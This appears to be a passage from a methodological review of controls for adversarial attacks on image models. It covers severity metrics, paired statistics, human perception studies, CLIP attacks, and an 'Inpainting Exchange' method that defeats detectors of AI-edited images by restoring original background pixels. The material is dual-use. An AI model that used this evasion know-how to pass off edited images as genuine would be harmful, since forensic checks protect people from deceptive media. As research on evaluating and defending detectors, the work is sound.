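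The researchers acknowledge that the control is imperfect, because the pasted lines also interrupt the outlines of objects. Some of the harm in the "grid lines only" column may therefore come from disrupted shape, and if so, the difference understates the effect of shape. The control is still far more informative than a blur would have been, because it reproduces the specific side effect that might have caused the failures.

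### Matching the severity

To match a control to an attack, one needs a measure of severity, and the common measures disagree. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the average squared change in the colour values:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher value means a smaller change. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the two images' features inside a neural network, and a lower value means they are more alike.

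If an experimenter matches images by PSNR alone, a slight brightening can count as equal to visible grain. Suppose a grey window has an average brightness of 128 and a standard deviation of 10. Adding 8 to every pixel gives the same PSNR, 30.1 decibels, as randomly adding or subtracting 8 at each pixel. But with the usual constants, SSIM is about 0.998 for the brighter window and 0.80 for the noisy one.

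Pixel norms, which measure the total or largest change in the colour values, have the same weakness. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to strengthen a change to a picture until they could just notice it, and analysed the answers of the 42 people who passed attention checks. If a norm measured visibility, all just-noticeable versions of a picture should have had the same norm.

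Two changes with the same pixel norm can differ in how visible they are to people. On a picture of a cat, people needed a median change of 62 steps to notice 288 altered red values scattered across the image, but only 37 steps when the same number of values lay around the eyes. At equal strength, every pixel norm has the same value for both patterns, so choosing a different norm cannot fix the problem. On a picture of a macaw, the median Euclidean norm of a just-noticeable adversarial perturbation was about 1,049, compared with 4,402 for a change that moved every value towards mid-grey. If the shift towards grey were used as a control and matched to the attack by Euclidean norm, it would be much less visible than the attack.

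SSIM and distances between network features did not match people's judgements either. On the macaw, the median feature distance was 13.6 for just-noticeable adversarial changes and 1.8 for just-noticeable scattered red dots. This gap is expected, because adversarial perturbations are designed to move a network's features. It suggests that a control matched to an attack by a network-based measure such as LPIPS may look considerably worse than the attacked image, which would make the test conservative. The pixel 3-norm was the best measure Sen and colleagues tried, but it still varied a good deal. Their study covered only three pictures and did not include blur or JPEG compression.

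Visibility may not be the right thing to match. Some detectors fail on JPEG compression that people can't see, while an obvious change in colour may not change CLIP's label. People's judgements are relevant to the claim that an attack makes the picture look worse, but to test whether it destroys information, the experimenter also needs to measure what happens to fine detail.

Shirian and colleagues carefully matched capped and uncapped attacks by the sum of all their changes to the colour values. The attacks limit this sum but may use less than the limit, so the researchers measured the sum that each successful capped attack had used and made it the limit for the uncapped attack on the same image. The two perturbations had about the same total size, but the capped one had lower peaks and spread over more of the image. In separate tests on ImageNet, some capped attacks also had lower LPIPS.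 Perturbations matched on one measure can therefore differ on others. A reasonable rule is to report several measures and choose a control that is at least as severe as the attack on each of them.

### Comparing the results

Every image should appear in both the attack and the control condition. One can then count $b$, the images that the system gets wrong only under attack, and $c$, those it gets wrong only under the control. For $n$ images, the excess effect and its standard error are

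$$E = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a system is tested on the same 500 images under both conditions and gets 80 per cent right under the control and 72 per cent right under attack. It gets 60 images right only under the control ($b=60$) and 20 right only under attack ($c=20$). The excess effect is 8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 11.4. If each condition had used a different set of 500 images, the interval would run from 2.7 to 13.3.

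Pairing also matters for measures of severity. Shirian and colleagues compared LPIPS only on images where both versions of an attack succeeded, so that differences in where each version succeeded could not distort the comparison. The result applies only to those images, which may be easier to attack than the rest.

A claim that blur has *no* effect needs a different test from a claim that an attack has one, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was small. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand on a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. A test at the 5 per cent level uses a 90 per cent interval.

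For example, a system tested on 100 images with a margin of 3 percentage points might get 6 wrong only when they are blurred and 4 wrong only when they are clean. Its accuracy falls by 2 points, which is not statistically significant, but the 90 per cent interval runs from −3.2 to 7.2 points. That extends beyond the margin, so the test doesn't establish that blur is harmless. With 5,000 images and the same proportions, the interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7 points. The loss is now statistically significant, but the interval is within the margin, so performance on blurred and clean images counts as equivalent.

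Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95 per cent of an attack's success, a threshold they set in advance. They compared the measured success rate with this threshold but didn't require a confidence interval to lie above it, and in one case the attack kept 95.45 per cent. This is a useful summary but weaker than an equivalence test.

Performance near chance can hide an effect. In Nebioglu and colleagues' test, the CLIP-based detector of Ojha and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.552 on ordinary inpainted images and 0.550 after Inpainting Exchange. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness because accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall. Nebioglu and colleagues rightly call this a floor effect. The detector's AUC fell from 0.632 to 0.592, a loss of about 30 per cent of its advantage over chance.

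Accuracy below chance can show that a perturbation does more than remove information. On a balanced ten-class test, a system that receives no useful information should get about 10 per cent right. If a perturbation lowers accuracy to zero, it must be steering the answers, or at least making the images misleading. This reasoning does not work for a fake-image detector when only the fakes change, because ordinary compression can make fakes score as more real than untouched photographs.

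A fair test of a detector therefore has to treat real and fake images alike except where the attack requires a difference. All images should have the same size and file format and go through the same saving steps. Nebioglu and colleagues, for instance, used the same JPEG procedure for real, inpainted and exchanged images. If the attack alters only fakes, the control should too. A second control that alters both groups can then show whether the detector no longer ranks real and fake images correctly or only needs a different threshold.

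## An editing attack on detectors compared with blur and compression

Inpainting Exchange makes detectors fail by restoring the original pixels around an AI edit. Nebioglu and colleagues tested it on 30,000 photographs of faces, streets, rooms and mixed subjects. Each photograph comes in three versions: the original, the ordinary edit, and the edit with the original pixels restored around it. In half of the photographs, the generated content covers at most about 4 per cent of the image.

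The procedure is the same for every picture and uses no information about any detector, which rules out the directed perturbation explanation. The remaining explanations are general degradation and a quality cue.

### Blur, compression and a spot of light

The claim that the attack is "not mere image degradation" rests on a comparison with blur, JPEG compression and an added spot of light. Nebioglu and colleagues list each detector's scores on the corrupted images, but not next to its score on the ordinary edits, which is the starting point for measuring any loss. With that score from their main results, one can work out the share of the attack's damage that a corruption reproduces:

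$$S = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ordinary}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ordinary}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{exchanged}}}$$

CLIP 10 and CLIP 10+ in the table are two versions of the detector by Cozzolino and colleagues. Only CLIP 10+ had compressed and resized images in its training set. SPAI learns the frequency patterns of real photographs and flags images that do not fit them. The last column gives the share for the most harmful of the three corruptions.

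| Detector | Ordinary edit | Blur | JPEG | Light spot | Exchange | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.519 | 10% |
| Commercial A | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.578 | 9% |
| Commercial B | 0.935 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.918 | 0.588 | 30% |
| CLIP 10+ | 0.844 | 0.728 | 0.770 | 0.879 | 0.673 | 68% |
| CLIP 10 | 0.845 | 0.762 | 0.619 | 0.897 | 0.606 | 95% |
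| SPAI | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 95% |

The claim is convincing for the convolutional detector of Corvi and colleagues. Blur lowers its AUC from 0.989 to 0.944 and the attack lowers it to 0.519, so the loss from blur is only about 10 per cent of the loss from the attack.

The claim that the attack does more than degrade image quality is much less convincing for CLIP 10+, where blur reproduces 68 per cent of the loss. Compression reproduces 43 per cent, even though the detector's developers described it as basically insensitive to compression. For CLIP 10, compression at quality 80 lowers AUC almost as much as the attack does. It lowers accuracy slightly more, to 0.503 compared with 0.509 under the attack. CLIP 10 appears in only one of the study's two tables of corruption results.

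For SPAI, whether the exchange attack looks unusually harmful depends entirely on which corruption it is compared with. Blur and compression raise SPAI's AUC, but the light spot does nearly as much harm as the attack.

The accuracy of CLIP 10+ follows a similar pattern over a narrower range, falling from 0.658 on ordinary edits to 0.607 under blur and 0.563 under the attack, so blur reproduces 54 per cent of the loss. But accuracy on ordinary edits is only 16 percentage points above guessing. The detector flags 36 per cent of the ordinary edits, 26 per cent of the blurred ones and 17 per cent of the exchanged ones. The argument works only if the detector copes with blur, and CLIP 10+ does poorly even on undamaged edits. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about the CLIP-based detectors.

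### What the researchers degraded, and how much

The constant false-alarm rate of CLIP 10+ has already suggested that the researchers degraded only the fakes, and the other open detectors show the same pattern. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the rate follows from a detector's precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

The rate stays at about 0.5 per cent for the detector of Corvi and colleagues and 42 per cent for SPAI. For commercial detector A, it rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 per cent under the corruptions, but in a test of 1,000 images that could be a difference of two photographs.

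The light spot *raises* the AUC of both CLIP-based detectors in the table, an odd result that the one-sided design explains. A bright patch carries no information about whether a tool generated part of a picture, but it can help to separate the groups when only the fakes have one. The exchange also alters only fakes, so the corruptions are a fair comparison in this respect.

Matching severity is harder. Nebioglu and colleagues used one standard setting for each corruption, without matching it to the attack. An exact match may not exist, because the exchange brings a picture closer to the original photograph, while a blur with a sigma of 3 plainly damages it. The blur is therefore useful only as a deliberately harsh control. It serves that purpose well for the detector of Corvi and colleagues, whose score it harms much less than the exchange does, despite damaging the picture much more. Even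 CLIP 10+ has an AUC 0.055 lower under the exchange than under blur. General degradation can't easily explain that difference, though this is not because the detector is robust.

### An attack that improves the picture

The difference between an edited picture and the original photograph has a part inside the edited area and a part outside it. The exchange leaves the inside alone and sets the outside part to zero:

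$$e_{\text{ordinary}} = e_{\text{inside}} + e_{\text{outside}}, \qquad e_{\text{exchanged}} = e_{\text{inside}}$$

Nebioglu and colleagues found that 43 per cent of the total change to the colour values in an ordinary edit lies outside the edited area. Restoring the original pixels there removes this change. It also improves SSIM and LPIPS scores measured against the original photograph, because most of the picture is then identical to the original.

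Detectors do worse on the exchanged image than on the ordinary edit, but they should do at least as well if lost quality caused their failures. This is the study's best argument against general degradation as the cause, and it doesn't require the detector to tolerate blur. It also applies to CLIP 10+, although that detector's low starting performance limits how much we can infer from the size of its loss.

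SSIM and LPIPS compare a picture with its original and may miss a new flaw, such as a visible seam around the edited area. People's judgements in a separate study make such a flaw less likely. In that study, 153 people each judged whether each of 20 pictures was real or AI-edited. They called 63.8 per cent of the ordinary edits AI-edited, but only 56.2 per cent of the exchanged images. They also called 28.4 per cent of the real photographs AI-edited, so they still did better than guessing.

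The drop was largest in celebrity portraits where the edit lay away from the face. People caught 70.6 per cent of the ordinary edits in these portraits and 55.1 per cent of the exchanged ones. In indoor scenes without faces, they caught 57.9 and 57.3 per cent. People were apparently noticing slight damage that the editing tool had done to faces outside the requested edit, and the exchange repaired it.

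*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) reports another case in which improving an image does harm. Generative super-resolution, which adds plausible fine detail to a picture, significantly weakened the traces that forensic methods use. A general loss of quality does not easily explain this, but super-resolution also replaces the pixels of the whole image, so it is a less clean test than the exchange.

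### Photographs with no generated content

If detectors rely on a trace of processing, they should flag real photographs that carry only that trace. The sham run by Nebioglu and colleagues tests this by passing real photographs through the autoencoder and doing nothing else to them. The table gives the share of pictures that four detectors flagged as fake. The figures for untouched photographs are calculated from the detectors' published accuracy and recall.

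| Detector | Untouched photograph | Autoencoder only | Ordinary edit | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues | 0.5% | 91% | 89% | 11% |
| DDA | 3% | 94% | 98% | 20% |
| C2P-CLIP | 26% | 68% | 66% | 38% |
| SPAI | 42% | 61% | 74% | 51% |

Corvi and colleagues' detector and the CLIP-based C2P-CLIP flag a real photograph that has been through the autoencoder about as often as an actual edit. C2P-CLIP flags 68 per cent of these photographs, but it also flags 26 per cent of untouched ones, so the rise is 42 points, which is still large. SPAI's rise is only 19 points. DDA's result is expected, because its developers trained it to treat autoencoder copies of real photographs as fakes.

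In a reverse test, the researchers kept the tool's version of the background and put the real pixels back into the edited area, which removed the generated content. The share of images flagged changed by only 1 or 2 percentage points for four of the six detectors. When the researchers restored the background instead, the share flagged by Corvi and colleagues' detector fell by 78 points.

Nebioglu and colleagues calculate that the background counts 36 to 78 times as much as the generated content for those four detectors, and about twice as much for the other two, SPAI and B-Free. The larger ratios are unstable because their denominators are only 1 or 2 points, so the two differences in points are more informative. The ratios don't cover C2P-CLIP, CLIP 10 or CLIP 10+.

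Their figure of 97 per cent means that the autoencoder alone produces 97 per cent of the change that the complete editing process makes to the background's frequency spectrum. This identifies the autoencoder as the source of the trace, but it doesn't mean that the trace causes 97 per cent of detection failures.

### Could the photographs simply look soft?

An autoencoder copy is slightly smoother than the original photograph. A detector that associated smoothness with fakes would flag the copy because of this general degradation, without recognising anything specific to the autoencoder. The natural control is a real photograph blurred to the same degree, but Nebioglu and colleagues do not report one.

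Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, used this control in a related study. For a photograph $x$ and its autoencoder copy $R(x)$, Pandey chose the width of the blur so that the blurred photograph $\tilde{x}$ satisfied

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{PSNR}(x,R(x))$$

One of Pandey's detectors learned from real photographs, autoencoder copies of them labelled as fake, and, as a control, blurred photographs labelled as real. Without the blurred photographs, the share of degraded real photographs that it wrongly flagged as fake rose from 5.0 to 29.8 per cent on one benchmark. Training on autoencoder copies can therefore easily teach a detector that soft pictures are fake.

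Pandey also applied the control to CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder without training a detector. The test measures how far an image's representation moves when the image is passed through an autoencoder. Generated images should move less because they have already been through one. In CLIP's middle layers, this measure separated generated from real images with an AUC of 0.85 at layer 14. But blurred real photographs also moved less than sharp ones, with an AUC of 0.83 at layer 12 and 0.73 at layer 14, so the measure was partly detecting smoothness rather than traces of an autoencoder. From layer 16 on, it separated blurred from sharp photographs at about chance level.

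In the corruption tests of Nebioglu and colleagues, blurring the ordinary edits made most detectors flag fewer of them. The share fell from 89 to 54 per cent for the detector of Corvi and colleagues, and from 36 to 26 per cent for CLIP 10+. If these detectors treated softness as a sign of a fake, blur should have raised the share. This evidence is indirect and not conclusive, since a strong blur may also remove the autoencoder's trace. SPAI did flag more of the blurred edits (85 per cent instead of 74), so softness may well explain part of its response to the autoencoder. C2P-CLIP, the only CLIP-based detector with a published autoencoder-only result, was not in the corruption test, so the question remains open for it.

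### File format, noise and seams

Using the same JPEG procedure for all three versions of each picture rules out the file-format shortcut, but the versions still have different processing histories. Many photographs carry traces of earlier compression, along with the fixed noise pattern of the camera's sensor. The editing tool's autoencoder destroys the sensor pattern across the whole picture, and the exchange restores it outside the edited area. The quality cue explanation therefore has two versions: detectors may respond to something the autoencoder adds, or to the absence of something real photographs normally have. The exchange reverses both changes at once.

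In a test relevant to the second version, the researchers replaced the noise in ordinary edits with artificial noise that had realistic camera statistics. If general noise statistics were the cue, this should have fooled detectors about as well as restoring the original pixels. But the detector of Corvi and colleagues still had an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.519 when the original pixels were restored. Its accuracy fell more than its AUC, from 0.942 to 0.833, mainly because its threshold no longer fitted. The researchers conclude that only the original pixels bring back the exact sensor and JPEG patterns. That is possible, but the detector might equally have recognised an autoencoder trace that survived the change of noise.

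The seam around the edited area is another possible cause of failure. When the researchers softened it, the detectors still did far worse than on ordinary edits, and seven ways of blending all gave accuracies between 0.53 and 0.62. A hard seam is therefore not the main problem for most detectors. The result is less clear for CLIP 10+, whose AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.728 with a softened seam, recovering about a third of the loss. Its AUC on blurred ordinary edits also happens to be 0.728, so blur lowers it as much as this version of the attack does. CLIP 10's AUC fell from 0.606 to 0.566 with a softened seam, so softening has no consistent effect on the two CLIP-based detectors.

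### The edited area and the background on their own

Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors fail on exchanged images because the small generated area contains too little to detect. They trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, on crops of the edited area alone. It classified such crops with an accuracy of 0.887, so the generated content is recognisable when cropped out.

On whole pictures with ordinary edits, the crop-trained network scored 0.707, against 0.952 for one trained on whole pictures. The researchers treat the 25-point gap as a measure of how much standard training relies on traces across the picture. The measure is rough at best, because a network trained only on close-ups is at a disadvantage when the same content takes up 4 per cent of the frame.

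A simple classifier given only the background's frequency spectrum separated real photographs from ordinary edits with an AUC of 0.941. Colour and texture were much less useful, with AUCs of 0.612 and 0.658. For exchanged images, the AUC is necessarily 0.5 because the background is a copy of the original.

Comparing edits of equal size helps separate the effect of a small edit from that of the restored background. Among edits covering less than 5 per cent of the picture, B-Free, a detector whose training fakes come from inpainting, caught 95 per cent of ordinary edits but 51 per cent of the matching exchanged images, which contained the same generated pixels. Catching half of the fakes is far better than guessing, because B-Free flags only about 3 per cent of real photographs, so Nebioglu and colleagues are too harsh in describing this result as chance. B-Free's overall AUC on exchanged images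 is 0.873, which shows that a detector can use the generated content when its training encourages it to.

### Four amounts of background change

If the trace in the background drives detection, edits made with tools that leave a stronger trace should be easier to detect. Nebioglu and colleagues compared four editing pipelines using Corvi and colleagues' detector. A pipeline's autoencoder stores the picture in several channels, and more channels preserve more detail.

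| Pipeline | Change to the background | Accuracy, ordinary edits | Accuracy, exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-channel autoencoder, older | 2.41 | 0.951 | 0.549 |
| 4-channel autoencoder, newer | 2.18 | 0.917 | 0.566 |
| 16-channel autoencoder | 1.63 | 0.882 | 0.571 |
| No autoencoder | 0.00 | 0.548 | 0.548 |

Detection accuracy on ordinary edits rises with the amount of change to the background (correlation 0.99). After the exchange, accuracy stays flat regardless of that change. The last row is the strongest evidence because its pipeline never alters the background, and its ordinary edits are as hard to detect as exchanged ones.

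Four points are weak evidence of a correlation, and one of them lies far from the rest. Without that point, the correlation is still 0.98, but almost any three points in the same order would give a high value. The pipelines also differ in how well they generate content. The test used only one detector, so it provides little evidence of how a CLIP-based detector would respond to different doses.

The results on faces fit this account less well. The exchange reduced the spectral difference between real and edited pictures from 23.4 to 1.9 on the study's scale for indoor scenes, but only from 15.3 to 12.9 for faces. Yet the detectors failed on all the collections, including faces. The researchers suggest that earlier processing of the face pictures had added noise to their spectra. If so, this spectral measure does not fully capture whatever the detectors use.

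### Other studies of re-rendered pictures

Earlier work had found that detectors react when a generator has processed real content. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) reports that a detector flagged most real images that had passed through Stable Diffusion, an image generator, although the detector had not been trained on such images. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes edits that re-render the whole picture from edits that keep the original background. Synthetic-image detectors could recognise the re-rendered pictures as fake but could not locate the edit.

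In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested newer detectors on the same collection. Their best detector, built on the self-supervised encoder DINOv3, had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.92 on pictures that two generators had re-rendered completely. Its AUC was 0.69 when the test also included edits that kept the original background. This agrees with the exchange results, although the two kinds of edit are not matched picture by picture.

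Another comparison by Pandolfini and colleagues seems to contradict this. Across all their collections, edits that left the rest of the picture unchanged were easier to detect than edits that re-rendered all of it. The same detector had an AUC of 0.71 on the first group and 0.60 on the second, and a CLIP-based one had 0.59 and 0.53. But the groups differ in the size of the edited area as well as in the background. That area averages 56 per cent of the picture for several tools in the first group and under 6 per cent for several in the second. Nebioglu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the generated content identical.

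Pandolfini and colleagues also report how compression affects older detectors. On completely re-rendered pictures from one generator, JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered the AUC of Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector from 0.82 to 0.70, but that of Corvi and colleagues' detector only from 1.00 to 0.99. As in the exchange study, a compression test is therefore much more informative about an attack on Corvi and colleagues' detector than about one on the CLIP-based detector.

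### Semantic cues in CLIP-based detectors

Nebioglu and colleagues note that the artificial noise and the exchange leave the CLIP-based detectors with similarly low accuracy. They consider this consistent with CLIP relying on semantic cues (what a picture shows) rather than low-level traces.

The AUC figures suggest otherwise. CLIP 10+ has an AUC of 0.844 on ordinary edits, 0.813 with artificial noise and 0.673 under the exchange, so the noise accounts for only 18 per cent of the attack's loss. Its accuracies with the noise and under the exchange, 0.593 and 0.563, are similar because it misses most fakes in both conditions. CLIP 10's accuracies differ more. It scores 0.558 with artificial noise, slightly above its result on ordinary edits, and 0.509 under the exchange. At its threshold, it catches about 12 per cent of the fakes with the noise and 2.5 per cent under the exchange.

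An ordinary edit and its exchanged version also show the same scene with the same generated object, so a detector that judged only the broad content should score them about equally. Artificial noise lowered AUC by 0.031 for CLIP 10+ and 0.082 for CLIP 10, compared with 0.015 for the detector of Corvi and colleagues. If the CLIP-based detectors ignored low-level traces, noise should have affected them less than it affected that detector.

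There is a stronger case for semantic cues than the one the researchers make. An editing tool can change the meaning of the background. In portraits where the face was not the part being edited, a face-recognition network rated the altered face's similarity to the original at 0.912, compared with 1 for an unaltered face. A CLIP-based detector might detect slightly wrong faces or lettering. New noise would leave those errors in place and the exchange would remove them, which also fits the AUC figures. The researchers split their human results by the presence of faces and text, but do not report the same split for CLIP 10+.

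Other work suggests that CLIP-based detectors use both the content of a scene and its small-scale texture. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) shuffled the patches of images, which breaks up the scene but keeps the texture. Of five detectors, only the CLIP-based one improved significantly, apparently because the scene had been interfering with detection. *NS-Net* (2025) similarly argues that semantic information in CLIP's features makes it harder to detect the traces left by a generator, and removes that information to improve detection.

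A CLIP model easily learns the background trace with suitable training. Nebioglu and colleagues fine-tuned one on ordinary edits to an accuracy of 0.984. On exchanged images, its accuracy fell to 0.598, but its AUC was still 0.825. The AUC of a ResNet-50 with the same training fell to 0.682. The CLIP model had evidently learned something about the generated content as well, and its low accuracy was partly due to the threshold.

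Detectors that keep the encoder frozen may have less access to the trace. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers on recent encoders, including several of CLIP's type. The classifiers were very good at detecting fully generated images but poor at detecting real photographs that had only been through an autoencoder. In Pandey's training-free test, CLIP's AUC dropped from 0.85 at layer 14 to 0.59 at the final layer.

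A detector's training data also affects which images it flags. In Pandey's experiments with DINOv3, classifiers trained on generated images flagged 15 to 25 per cent of autoencoder copies. A classifier trained on such copies flagged 50 per cent of them using features from the final layer and 98 per cent using features from the middle layers. C2P-CLIP's 68 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how other CLIP-based detectors would respond to the same photographs.

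## Controls that keep a perturbation's size and remove its aim

Inpainting Exchange uses no information about any detector, whereas an attacker fits an adversarial perturbation to a model and an image. If that fit causes the failure, a pattern of the same size that isn't fitted to them should do little harm. Elsayed and colleagues tested this prediction on neural networks and on people, with more thorough controls than most researchers have since tried on CLIP.

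### Flipped perturbations

The photographs showed cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, Elsayed and colleagues computed a perturbation that made ten convolutional networks mistake the object for the other member of its pair. They set epsilon to 32, which made the patterns visible on a screen, but anyone with time to look could still recognise the object. The control images had the same patterns turned upside down.

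The best check uses two networks that played no part in computing the perturbations. The attack fooled them on 57 to 89 per cent of the images, while the flipped perturbations changed no more than about 1.5 per cent of their predictions. The size of the perturbation therefore explains almost none of these failures. Results for the ten original networks are weaker evidence, because the researchers kept only the images that fooled all ten.

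The researchers then tested 38 people. Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns, and people pressed one of two buttons to identify it. Most made more mistakes under the attack than under the flipped control: 22 of 35 people on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. The average difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

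### A choice between two wrong answers

Elsayed and colleagues also made people choose between two wrong answers, such as "dog" and "cat" for an aeroplane. Epsilon was slightly larger here, at 40.

The test works even if people strongly prefer one word. Let $p$ be the probability that someone answers "dog" when the perturbation aims at "dog", and $q$ the probability of the same answer when it aims at "cat". Each target appears equally often, so people choose the target at a rate of

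$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-q) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p-q)$$

If the perturbation only makes the aeroplane harder to see, its target doesn't affect the answer, so $p = q$ and the rate is one half, even if everyone answers "dog" every time. A higher rate means that the target influenced the answer.

The rate was significantly above one half for all three pairs. It was highest for spiders and snakes, the pair with the weakest result against the flipped control. The effect was clearest when people answered quickly and was not significant among their slowest answers.

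### Could the perturbation hide part of the object?

Flipping a perturbation keeps its size but changes which parts of the picture it covers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the original perturbation might obscure the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped copy might leave them visible. People would then make more mistakes with the original than with the flipped copy because it hid those features, regardless of which class the attack targeted.

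A follow-up experiment tested whether obscured features could explain the effect by giving 50 new people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5 per cent under the attack and 8.9 per cent under the flipped control, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. In the original brief-viewing data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 to 9 points. Obscured features could therefore account for a good part of the original effect, although the perturbation's aim may also have influenced people who had unlimited time.

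Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments that avoid this problem in different ways. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The perturbations were much smaller than before, with an epsilon of 2, 4, 8 or 16. In the table, bias is the percentage of choices that went to the version the networks favoured, minus 50.

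| Versions of the photograph | People | Bias, 95% interval | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| More like its true class, and less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.29 |
| Aimed at a wrong class, and the same pattern flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.26 |
| Aimed at two different wrong classes | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.25 |

Partial eta squared is a measure of effect size from 0 to 1. Here it compares the average bias with the variation between people.

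In the comparison within the true class, a perturbation might make a cat more catlike just by sharpening the picture. Flipping the perturbation left to right gives a control with the same size and texture, but in a further test the aimed version looked more distorted than the flipped one. People might have used that distortion to choose, though the researchers' analysis suggested they did not.

The experiment with two wrong classes best controls for both distortion and hidden features. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People were sometimes asked which version of such a pair looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the clearer picture would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, for 50 per cent agreement overall. A difference in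 image quality therefore does not explain the measured bias, which requires people's choices to change with the question.

The effect on people is small. At an epsilon of 2, they chose the predicted version 52 per cent of the time in this experiment, while a network that had not helped to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. The result shows that a perturbation's aim can influence people, but we can't tell from it how many of the mistakes in the brief-viewing test came from the aim and how many from hidden features.

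### Random noise against CLIP

Published tests of CLIP rarely include flipped, shuffled or wrong-target perturbations. Random noise is more common, though researchers often include it for another purpose. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tried adding noise to images as a simple defence against attacks. They also measured its effect on clean images, so their results can serve as a control.

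The noise changed each colour value by a random amount between −4 and 4 steps. The attack changed each value by at most 1 step, in the direction that made the correct label less likely. The table shows CLIP's zero-shot accuracy in per cent on five of the 16 collections, and its average over all 16.

| Collection | Clean | Noise, up to 4 steps | Attack, up to 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.7 | 59.3 | 1.2 |
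| CIFAR-10 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 0.7 |
| STL-10 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 11.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6 | 53.2 | 0.03 |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 52.0 | 52.7 | 0.1 |
| Average of 16 | 61.5 | 61.6 | 2.7 |

On average, the attack lowers accuracy by 58.9 points more than the noise does. The noise is also larger, with a root-mean-square size of about 2.3 steps, compared with at most 1 for the attack. Its texture is a reasonable match too, since *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* found that perturbations from this type of attack resemble noise. When Xing and colleagues raised the attack's limit to 4 steps, accuracy fell to 0.09 per cent. Comparing the noise with this stronger attack is a less strict test, because random noise is usually weaker than an attack with the same limit.

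The averages slightly understate the harm from noise because they include an accuracy gain of more than 10 points on EuroSAT. On the other 15 collections, noise lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points on average. The largest loss, on CIFAR-10, was only 4 points.

CLIP's tolerance of this noise is consistent with its large losses in the corruption tests, where the noise was much stronger. Dahal and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation nearly 50 times as large. The comparison by Xing and colleagues shows only that a few steps of random change would not do the same harm as the attack.

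PCAM provides evidence that doesn't depend on matching the noise to the attack. The dataset has two classes, images with tumour tissue and images without, and CLIP gets 52 per cent of the clean images right, hardly better than guessing. Under the attack, CLIP gets almost every image wrong, and lost information alone can't push accuracy that far below chance.

Recovering accuracy without the original image is also evidence that an attack did not destroy the information needed to classify it. Xing and colleagues combined CLIP's results over nine flipped or cropped versions of each attacked image. Average accuracy rose from 2.7 to 33.3 per cent, although flipping and cropping don't restore lost detail. They also computed a second perturbation that pushed the attacked image's embedding away from its position, without using the correct label. With a limit of 4 steps, this raised accuracy to 39.2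 per cent, while random noise with the same limit raised it to only 3.9 per cent.

The second perturbation recovered about 62 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack, so at least that share of the loss didn't come from destroyed information. Recovery was harder after the stronger attack, which had a limit of 4 steps. Accuracy was then 7.8 per cent with the nine versions and 20.6 per cent with the second perturbation. A better method might have recovered more, so the rest of the information was not necessarily gone.

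### Images that match too many captions

Most attacks on classifiers make a correct label less likely, as damage to the image could also do. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, instead searched for single images that match many captions unusually well. For a set of captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, they looked for an image $x$ that maximises its worst match:

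$$\max_x\; \min_k\; s(x,c_k)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity. Using the minimum prevents the search from finding an image that matches a few captions extremely well but not the rest.

CLIP gave each of ten famous paintings a similarity of 0.27 to 0.33 with its own title and artist. An image of random noise scored 0.12 to 0.18 with the ten titles. An existing picture whose colour values were changed by at most 15 steps scored 0.45 to 0.49 with every title, higher than any of the real paintings. The picture remained recognisable but had visible unnatural patterns.

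The noise image is a loose control because it replaces the whole picture instead of changing the same picture by as much as the attack does. Even so, lost quality is a poor explanation for the scores. Damage could make a picture match its own caption less well, but there is no obvious reason why it would make the picture match ten unrelated captions better than the paintings do. The effect also depended on the strength of the attack, and limits of 10 steps or less gave poor results.

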